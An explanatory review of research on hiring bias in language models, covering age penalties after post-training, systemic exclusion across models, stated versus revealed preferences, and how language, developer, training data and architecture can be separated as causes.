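The finding doesn't contradict the Olmo result, because a bias can emerge during fine-tuning in a form that depends on the base model. For example, one of Itzhak and colleagues' tests measures whether a model accepts an argument because its conclusion is believable. Both base models scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, most versions of T5 still scored positive and most versions of OLMo negative.

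For hiring, the study mainly suggests that the same fine-tuning data could produce a large age penalty in one model and a small one in another. It doesn't show that hiring bias comes mostly from pretraining. Only a few of the 32 biases concern social groups, and a tendency to anchor on numbers may have little in common with a preference for recent graduates. The experiment also left out preference optimisation. If the developers of GLM and Qwen released their fine-tuning data, researchers could test the role of pretraining much more directly by fine-tuning each base model on the other's data and repeating the age test.

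Newer evidence suggests that stereotypes, at least, form early in training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of models with up to 13 billion parameters. It measured whether each version assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, such as one describing Italy as full of lazy people rather than diligent ones. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of the first training stage, and later training changed it little. The paper concludes that developers need to tackle bias in the first training stage instead of relying on post-training.

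That advice goes further than their evidence, because they didn't test any decisions. A model may learn early that people associate age with outdated skills, but start using that association to choose applicants only after fine-tuning. This would reconcile their results with those of Bone and colleagues, but no one has yet measured both the association and its use in choosing applicants in the same saved versions of a model.

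### When nine of ten models reject the same applicant

A rejected applicant can usually try another employer, but this helps less if all employers use models that make similar choices. Bone and colleagues therefore measured systemic exclusion. An applicant counts as excluded under a given identity if at least nine of the ten models have a callback rate below 0.5, which means they chose the other person in more than half of the 20 trials:

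systemic exclusion rate = applicants with a callback rate below 0.5 in at least nine of ten models ÷ all applicants

The rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones. It would be about 1% if each model independently had an even chance of rejecting each applicant.

Better agreement on merit raises the share of applicants rejected by all ten models, even without any bias. Suppose one applicant in a pair has skills that clearly fit the job better. If all ten models recognise this, they will all reject the other applicant, whereas models that choose almost at random will split between the two. If the models always agreed, about half of all applicants would be rejected by every model, because only one applicant in each pair can be chosen.

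Bone and colleagues think this explains most of the increase. They averaged each applicant's callback rate over the eight identities, which removes the effect of identity, and compared these averages between models. With post-training, the average correlation between two models rose by 0.38, while the correlation between the models' responses to identity rose by only 0.09.

But models can agree without being right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of how well résumés fitted job adverts with scores from 20 models, all since superseded. The models tended to deviate from the human ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair from different companies. More accurate models had more similar errors. Some of the shared preferences that Bone and colleagues found may therefore be shared mistakes.

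The differences between groups are easier to attribute to bias, because the same applicants appear in every group. For the post-trained models, the exclusion rate averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Across all eight combinations of race, gender and age, it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, compared with 2.9% to 8.3% for the base models. The gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between them fell from 2.9 to 1.8, so the claim that post-training made exclusion more unequal holds only for the gap.

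These figures don't estimate how many people would fail to find work, because the ten models judged each applicant against the same rival for the same vacancy. A real applicant would meet different rivals at each employer. The exclusion rate also depends heavily on the task. When the models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rates across groups were between 47% and 55% for the post-trained models and below 1% for the base models. The age shift in that test was only −0.075 points, but older applicants again had the higher exclusion rates.

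Kim and colleagues, whose measure Bone and colleagues adapted, used a stricter cutoff. Each employer interviewed its top quarter of applicants, and an applicant counted as excluded if no employer interviewed them. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently. The researchers note that it is acceptable to exclude some people who are plainly unsuited to the job.

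They also simulated a market where 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. The number of people who found work was the same however similar the employers' models were. When every employer used the same model, successful applicants got jobs they liked more, because the applicants the model favoured had several offers to choose from. Employers did worse, since they were less likely to hire the applicants human raters thought best.

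### What models state about age and whom they choose

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which people express when asked, and revealed preferences, which they show through their choices. Language models' stated and revealed preferences about age seem to be opposite. In the twelve-language questionnaire by Guey and colleagues, nine of ten models leaned towards hiring older workers, but all ten post-trained models in the test by Bone and colleagues chose younger workers more often.

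The models' stated preference for older workers is weak. As with the statements about male and female managers, nine of the models on average disagreed with both versions, though most of them disagreed more strongly with the claim that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers. Only Llama 4 Maverick tended to agree that organisations benefit more from hiring older ones. So the conflict is mostly between a stated view that neither group is better and a tendency to choose younger applicants.

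The question format may explain some of this. *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 study of the mismatch between models' stated values and their choices, found that the size of the mismatch depended partly on whether models could give a neutral answer. When concrete scenarios allowed one, many models consistently answered "depends" or "equal preference". Bone and colleagues didn't allow a tie, so a slight preference was enough to decide who got the interview.

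A graduation year can also suggest how quickly an applicant advanced. The researchers changed the year without changing the job title, so a chief engineer could have graduated in 1996 or a couple of years ago. A model might prefer the recent graduate for having risen unusually fast. Giving both versions the same number of years in their current field, or matching the title to the age, would make the test fairer to the models. But many real older applicants compete with younger people who hold the same title, so the penalty could still affect them.

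Age bias could also differ between men and women. Guey and colleagues cite a study by Guilbeault and others in which ChatGPT rated older male applicants as more qualified. Bone and colleagues found that the age penalty was about the same for both sexes in most of the post-trained models, though in Nemotron it was about 2 points larger for White women than for White men.

These comparisons are loose because the studies used different models. GLM 4 had the largest gap against older applicants, while the later GLM-4.7 Flash leaned very slightly towards older workers in the questionnaire.

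### Small models and short profiles

The age penalty may differ in the models employers are most likely to buy. The largest model tested has 35 billion parameters. The researchers ran every model in a compressed form, which can change a model's gaps, as it did in Amsterdam's Dutch benchmark. The required answer format also left no room for reasoning, and reasoning removed the race and gender gaps from commercial models in one of Karvonen and Marks's tests.

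The prompts are further from real screening than those in most of the American experiments. They include no job history, so the graduation year is one of the few facts that distinguish two similar applicants, and it may carry more weight than it would in a full résumé. The occupations are mostly white-collar, and the only racial groups are Black and White.

The models come from four countries, but the prompts were all in English and the jobs were all American. Japanese employers might value seniority more than American ones do, and Japanese text might reflect that. The closest evidence, from the Japanese-adapted model Swallow, suggests the opposite, although the translation of its age labels was imperfect.

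Bone and colleagues have published their prompts and code, so others could translate the test and run it on the same 20 versions. Outside researchers could not make the same before-and-after comparison for GPT or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of those models. An employer that uses one can still check the released model for an age penalty by changing the graduation year on its own applicants' résumés.

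## Training data, language or architecture: which comparisons can tell

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows the effect of post-training, because the two share all their earlier training. To test any other proposed cause of hiring bias, researchers likewise need to change only that cause. Most cross-cultural hiring studies change several things together. Hoffstedde and colleagues, for instance, changed the language, names, résumé format and employer at once, so nobody can tell from their result what the Japanese language contributed.

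### Language

Language is the easiest cause to isolate because researchers can test the same model in two languages, which rules out differences in training and design without training a new model. But each test contains language in several places. The instructions and the résumé can each be in English or Chinese, and the applicant's name can be in Latin letters or Chinese characters, which gives eight versions. Four pairs of versions differ only in the language of the instructions, and the average change in the callback gap across those pairs is the effect of that language. Researchers can calculate the effects of the résumé's language and the name's script from the same eight versions.

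Changing the script can also change how much a name reveals. 李伟 is normally a man's name and 李薇 a woman's, but without tone marks both become Li Wei in Latin letters. A gender gap might then appear only with Chinese characters, because the Latin spelling doesn't distinguish the men from the women. Researchers could check this by having the model classify each applicant's gender in both scripts. They would also need the translation checks used for any multilingual prompt.

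Models that reason before answering complicate the comparison further because they may not reason in the prompt's language. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) varied the prompt language and the reasoning language separately in a test of moral judgements, with complete data for nine of 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini could not reason in Chinese even when told to. The instruction to reason in Chinese also described each model as a native Chinese speaker, which may itself have changed the answers. In a hiring version of the test, the instruction should specify only the reasoning language.

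No published hiring experiment appears to vary the instructions, the résumé and the script of the names separately. The closest is the test of the Japanese-adapted model Swallow, where switching to Japanese prompts helped Japanese names relative to White ones. But the switch also changed some of the wording, and it made the foreign names stand out because they were in Latin letters within Japanese text.

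### An invented example with two models

Suppose researchers give the same applications to one American and one Chinese model, in English and in Chinese. The table shows invented callback gaps between men and women, in percentage points. A positive number means men had the higher callback rate.

| | English | Chinese | Language effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model | +3 | +1 | −2 |
| Chinese model | +2 | −1 | −3 |
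| Developer effect | −1 | −2 | Interaction: −1 |

The effects come from subtraction:

- language effect = gap in Chinese − gap in English
- developer effect = Chinese model's gap − American model's gap
- interaction = language effect in the Chinese model − language effect in the American model

The interaction is −3 − (−2) = −1. Switching to Chinese moves the gap one point further in the Chinese model than in the American one, so the effect of language depends on the developer and vice versa.

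A study that tested only the American model in English and the Chinese model in Chinese would find a difference of four points (from +3 to −1). One of those points comes from the developer, two from the language and one from the interaction, but the researchers couldn't know this without the other two cells of the table.

A negative effect doesn't always mean less bias. Switching to Chinese brings the American model's bias closer to zero, but the Chinese model goes from favouring men by two points to favouring women by one.

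An interaction is also harder to measure than a single gap, because it combines the random error of four gaps. If each gap had an independent margin of error of ±1 point, a language effect would have a margin of about ±1.4 and the interaction ±2. The language effects in the example would then be distinguishable from zero, but the interaction would not. Reducing the interaction's margin to ±1 would take about four times as many applications.

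### Why a developer effect is not a training-data effect

The developer effects in the example come from comparing two finished products. Their developers may have used different training text, but they also made different choices about size, design, post-training and safety rules. Any of these could have produced the one- or two-point difference.

The training text of Chinese and American models may not differ in the way people expect. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* that about half the text on the web is in English, and developers everywhere need as much text as they can get. They also note that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the output of GPT models. If that is true, a Chinese model could have absorbed preferences from an American one. Chinese law requires models to reflect socialist values, so post-training or filtering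 could change a Chinese model's answers even if its original training text were identical to an American model's.

Researchers also can't estimate the effect of developer origin from one model per country. They need several from each, so that they can compare the difference between countries with the differences within them. The age test by Bone and colleagues allows a rough comparison. Their four post-trained Chinese models chose older applicants 1 to 13 points less often than younger ones, and the four American models 2 to 10 points less often. The gap averaged about 5 points for the Chinese models and 6.5 for the American ones, so knowing the developer's country would hardly help an employer predict a model's age gap.

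The results for race hint more strongly at a difference between Chinese and American models. In the test by Gao and colleagues, the three Chinese models favoured Black names by 1.0 to 1.6 points, while the six American models released from June 2025 onwards favoured them by only 0.1 to 0.7 points. But the Chinese models were large, and most of the American models were smaller or cheaper versions such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so size or price range could explain the pattern as well as origin does. Chinese culture is also not an obvious explanation for favouring Black American names in English.

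### Do models carry their home country's culture?

The most direct evidence comes from surveys of values rather than studies of hiring. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave six models a 24-question survey by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, which places countries on six cultural dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The models were DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, all since superseded. Each model answered in English and in Chinese, either with no stated nationality or with an instruction to answer as an American or a Chinese person. Luther and Brown ran each combination 20 times.

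The researchers added up the differences between a model's scores and a country's scores over the six dimensions:

distance = |difference on dimension 1| + … + |difference on dimension 6|

In the study, a distance of up to 90 counted as a strong match. In English with no stated nationality, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States, closer than any of the four OpenAI models. Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in all six combinations of language and nationality. The only strong match with China came from an American model, GPT-4.1, when prompted in Chinese.

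The distances are less reliable than they look, for two reasons. Each dimension needs a constant to fix its position on the scale, and Luther and Brown appear to have chosen constants that centred the models' results on 50. On Hofstede's published scores, the United States is closer to 50 than China is on most dimensions, so this choice alone could make models look American. They also changed the questions from what "you" feel to what "the average person" feels, so a model's answers might describe people in general instead of its own preferences.

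Haslett and colleagues avoided both problems and tested many more models, ten Chinese and ten American. Most date from 2024 and 2025, and all have since been superseded. The models answered 36 questions about moral values and 19 from the World Values Survey on whether actions such as divorce or tax fraud can be justified. The researchers measured how closely each model's pattern of answers resembled the patterns of thousands of Chinese and American people. They also varied the prompt language and the model's stated nationality, using the same kind of design as the invented example.

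All 20 models resembled the Americans more. The average difference in similarity on the World Values Survey was 0.30, and it was only 0.03 smaller in the Chinese models. The table shows how much the similarity rose when each factor matched the participants' country.

| Factor matching the participants' country | Moral values | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | +0.017 | +0.042 |
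| Stated nationality | +0.014 | +0.038 |
| Developer's country | +0.004 | +0.008 |

The prompt language mattered four to five times as much as the developer's country, though both effects were small. On one question, Chinese participants were less accepting of homosexuality than Americans, but the Chinese models were slightly more accepting than the American ones.

The World Values Survey results deserve more weight than the moral-values results. On the moral questions, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, so that questionnaire doesn't distinguish the two populations very well. The tiny p-values for developer origin are also misleading, because they rest on thousands of human participants but only 20 models.

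A May 2026 study of moral judgements found a clearer difference between developers, though again outside hiring. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked six models in nine languages how acceptable various actions were, from 1 to 5. Some scenarios depended on how well public institutions work, such as making an informal payment to an official for a permit. One exploratory part compared DeepSeek V3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 in English and Mandarin. These were the average ratings for the institutional scenarios in the first of two experiments:

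| | English | Mandarin | Language effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four American models | 2.94 | 2.84 | −0.10 |
| DeepSeek | 2.71 | 2.36 | −0.35 |
| Developer effect | −0.23 | −0.48 | Interaction: −0.25 |

DeepSeek was stricter in both languages, and the difference was about twice as large in Mandarin. The pattern was similar in the second experiment, where a randomly chosen rating from the American models was higher than one from DeepSeek about 58% of the time in Mandarin and 52% in English, counting ties as half. The English effect is a little under a third of the Mandarin one, though Powdthavee calls it an order of magnitude smaller.

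Powdthavee suspects that DeepSeek moderates Chinese-language content about corruption and government. This fits the results better than a general Chinese moral outlook does, because DeepSeek was no stricter than the American models on Mandarin dilemmas about private life, and was more lenient on them in the first experiment. But the comparison includes only one Chinese model, so it can't separate the effects of DeepSeek's own training from those of anything Chinese developers have in common. DeepSeek and GPT-4o also refused some of the Mandarin prompts about institutions in the second experiment, and the analysis excluded those refusals.

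None of this settles how models treat job applicants, since stated values can differ from hiring decisions. The hiring evidence gives little support to a home-country effect. In the language-only test by Tan and colleagues, all four models preferred Mandarin, and the American GPT-5-mini did so more strongly than the Chinese Qwen3-8B. The personality ratings collected by Choi and colleagues fit a home-country effect better, because ratings from both American models and American people showed larger differences between men and women than those from their Asian counterparts. However, that test included only three models on each side and no hiring decision.

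### Training data

To isolate the effect of training data, researchers would have to train the same architecture twice on different text. Developers rarely publish enough of their data and methods for outsiders to do this, and training a large model from scratch is very expensive. Researchers can run a cheaper test by taking a partly trained open model and rerunning the next part of its original training with altered text.

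*Pythia* (2023), which introduced a set of research models, changed the frequency of male and female pronouns in part of the training text and then tested which pronoun a model linked to an occupation. The altered text made the models' choices less stereotyped at every size tested. *Rewriting History* (2025) applied the same idea to a newer model family, but swapped pronouns only in documents that mention stereotyped professions. This reduced gender bias in both model sizes tested, for male-dominated and female-dominated professions.

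This is strong evidence that training text can cause a model to associate jobs with a gender. It doesn't show that the same text causes a callback gap, because neither test involved choosing applicants. No published hiring experiment appears to have changed the training text while keeping the design the same. One could work as follows:

1. Take a saved version of an open model from partway through its first stage of training.
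2. Continue training one copy on the original text and another on the same text with genders swapped in documents about jobs.
3. Give both copies identical post-training.
4. Repeat the whole process several times with different random settings.
5. Run the same correspondence experiment on every copy and compare the average callback gaps.

Researchers need to train each version more than once because two training runs on the same data can produce different biases. When Itzhak and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with different random settings, some biases were close to zero in one run and much larger in another. With only one run per version, researchers can't distinguish a small effect of the data from random variation.

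Their swap of fine-tuning data between OLMo and T5 doesn't isolate the effect of the original training text either, because the two base models differ in design as well as in the text they learned from. T5 uses one part of the network to read the prompt and another to write the answer, while OLMo uses the same part for both. When models with the same base had similar biases, the cause could have been the text, the design or both.

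In practice, training data most often changes when a model is adapted to a new language. GEITje, for example, is a version of Mistral trained further on Dutch text, so comparing the two keeps the architecture the same. But GEITje has had more training as well as different text. A fairer comparison would be with a copy of Mistral trained on the same amount of extra English text, so that only the language of the extra text differed.

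### Architecture

A model's architecture is the design of its network, including how many layers it has, how they connect and how the model combines information from different tokens. To isolate the effect of architecture on hiring bias, researchers would train different designs on the same text in the same way. No published hiring experiment appears to do this.

The closest test is about prescribing painkillers. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, trained nine small models from scratch, using three designs (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral) and three collections of text, one medical and two from the general web. Each model processed 89 billion tokens. The researchers then gave the models descriptions of patients in pain and compared how likely they were to name each drug when the prompt mentioned the patient's ethnicity, gender or age and when it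 didn't:

net bias = number of drugs more likely for the group − number of drugs less likely for the group

The training data affected the results. For elderly patients, models trained on medical text tended to make opioids less likely, while those trained on web text tended to make them more likely. Architecture also seemed to matter. When trained on one of the web collections, the Llama architecture made opioids more likely for every ethnic group except Asian patients, while the other two architectures tended to make them less likely for Middle Eastern patients.

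This is the right kind of experiment, but each combination had only one model, so part of the apparent effect of design could be random. The score also counts drugs without measuring how much their probabilities changed, so many tiny shifts can look like a large bias. The models, with 124 to 179 million parameters, were far too small to screen applicants. A hiring version of the experiment would need models large enough to follow instructions, with the same post-training for every design.

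Other claims about architecture rely on comparisons in which the training data also differ. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* reports that models based on the RoBERTa architecture tend to be more biased than those based on BERT. But RoBERTa has almost the same design as BERT. Its developers mainly changed the training, which ran for longer and used about ten times as much text, so the difference in bias is better evidence about training than about architecture.

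The same problem affects comparisons of models that already exist. Kim and colleagues found that two models with the same base architecture gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions 7.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, after controlling for other factors. Many models on the leaderboard they used are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so they share training text as well as architecture. The researchers couldn't repeat this analysis for résumés because developers often don't disclose the architecture of commercial models. For résumés, coming from the same company had no clear effect on how similar two models' errors were.

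Model size is easier to study because developers often train several sizes on similar data. Gao and colleagues found a much smaller racial gap in Llama-3.3-70B than in Llama-3.1-8B. This may be an effect of size, but the larger model was also released later and had different post-training. Comparing the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 would remove the difference in release, though models released together don't always get identical training.

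### Biases about groups that don't exist

A model can also form a bias while an employer is using it. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Princeton and the University of Chicago, tested this with a hiring game that psychologists had previously given to people. Each model played a hiring consultant in the fictional Toma City, whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The first version of the study covered 16 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, all since superseded.

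The game has 40 rounds. In each round, the model sees a job, such as lawyer or cleaner, and chooses among four applicants, one from each group. It then learns whether the hire succeeded and gets a point if so. In the main version, applicants from every group have a 90% chance of success in every job.

The models nevertheless tended to give each group its own type of job, more so than human players did. Suppose a model picks a Tufa as its first doctor and the hire succeeds. That success favors picking a Tufa for the next medical job, which will probably succeed too. The model may never get evidence that the Aima, Reku and Weki would have done equally well. Newer and larger models within a family generally separated the groups by job more strongly. Yildirim (2026) reports in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* that o3 did so most strongly.

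Stereotypes from the training data can't explain this sorting, since the groups don't exist outside the game. The sound of an invented name might still suggest certain jobs, so Wu and colleagues ran two checks. First, they gave five of the models one hiring decision at a time, without feedback, and found almost no link between groups and types of job. Second, they compared repeated games. If a model had associated the Tufa with law from the start, it should have hired them as lawyers in game after game, but the pairings of group and job mostly changed between games.

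Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception when it answered without explaining its reasoning. It repeated its pairings more than the other models did and had the strongest initial preferences, though these were weak. The check of initial preferences left out o3 and DeepSeek-R1, so it doesn't cover the model that sorted the groups most.

The experiment rules out inherited beliefs about the Tufa, but the habit of generalising about a group from one or two people could still come from training. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) found both new and inherited stereotypes in a simulated workplace. When models knew their colleagues only by number, they formed stereotypes that differed from one run to the next. When the colleagues had names and descriptions, the models matched people to jobs in line with familiar social stereotypes.

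The high success rate in Toma City probably encouraged the sorting, because a model that succeeds nine times out of ten gains little by trying someone else. Cutting the rate to 10% made the models explore more and reduced the sorting. More information about the candidates also helped. In a similar game about resettling refugees, adding age and education reduced the differences between ethnic groups more than adding hair colour and tattoos did. Real résumés contain much more information than either game, so the effect may be smaller in actual hiring.

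Telling the models to be fair helped only somewhat. The most effective change was to reward variety directly:

bonus = 1 ÷ (1 + number of people from the same group already hired for that type of job)

With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini spread the jobs more evenly than random choices would have. The researchers warn that the bonus can reduce the number of successful hires if groups differ in their training or experience.

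An ordinary correspondence experiment would miss this kind of bias because the model assesses each application separately, with no information about how earlier hires turned out. The risk is greater for an employer whose software stores past hires and their performance reviews. That employer could test the software by giving it a made-up hiring history in which success is unrelated to group, then checking whether its later recommendations still favour some groups for particular jobs.
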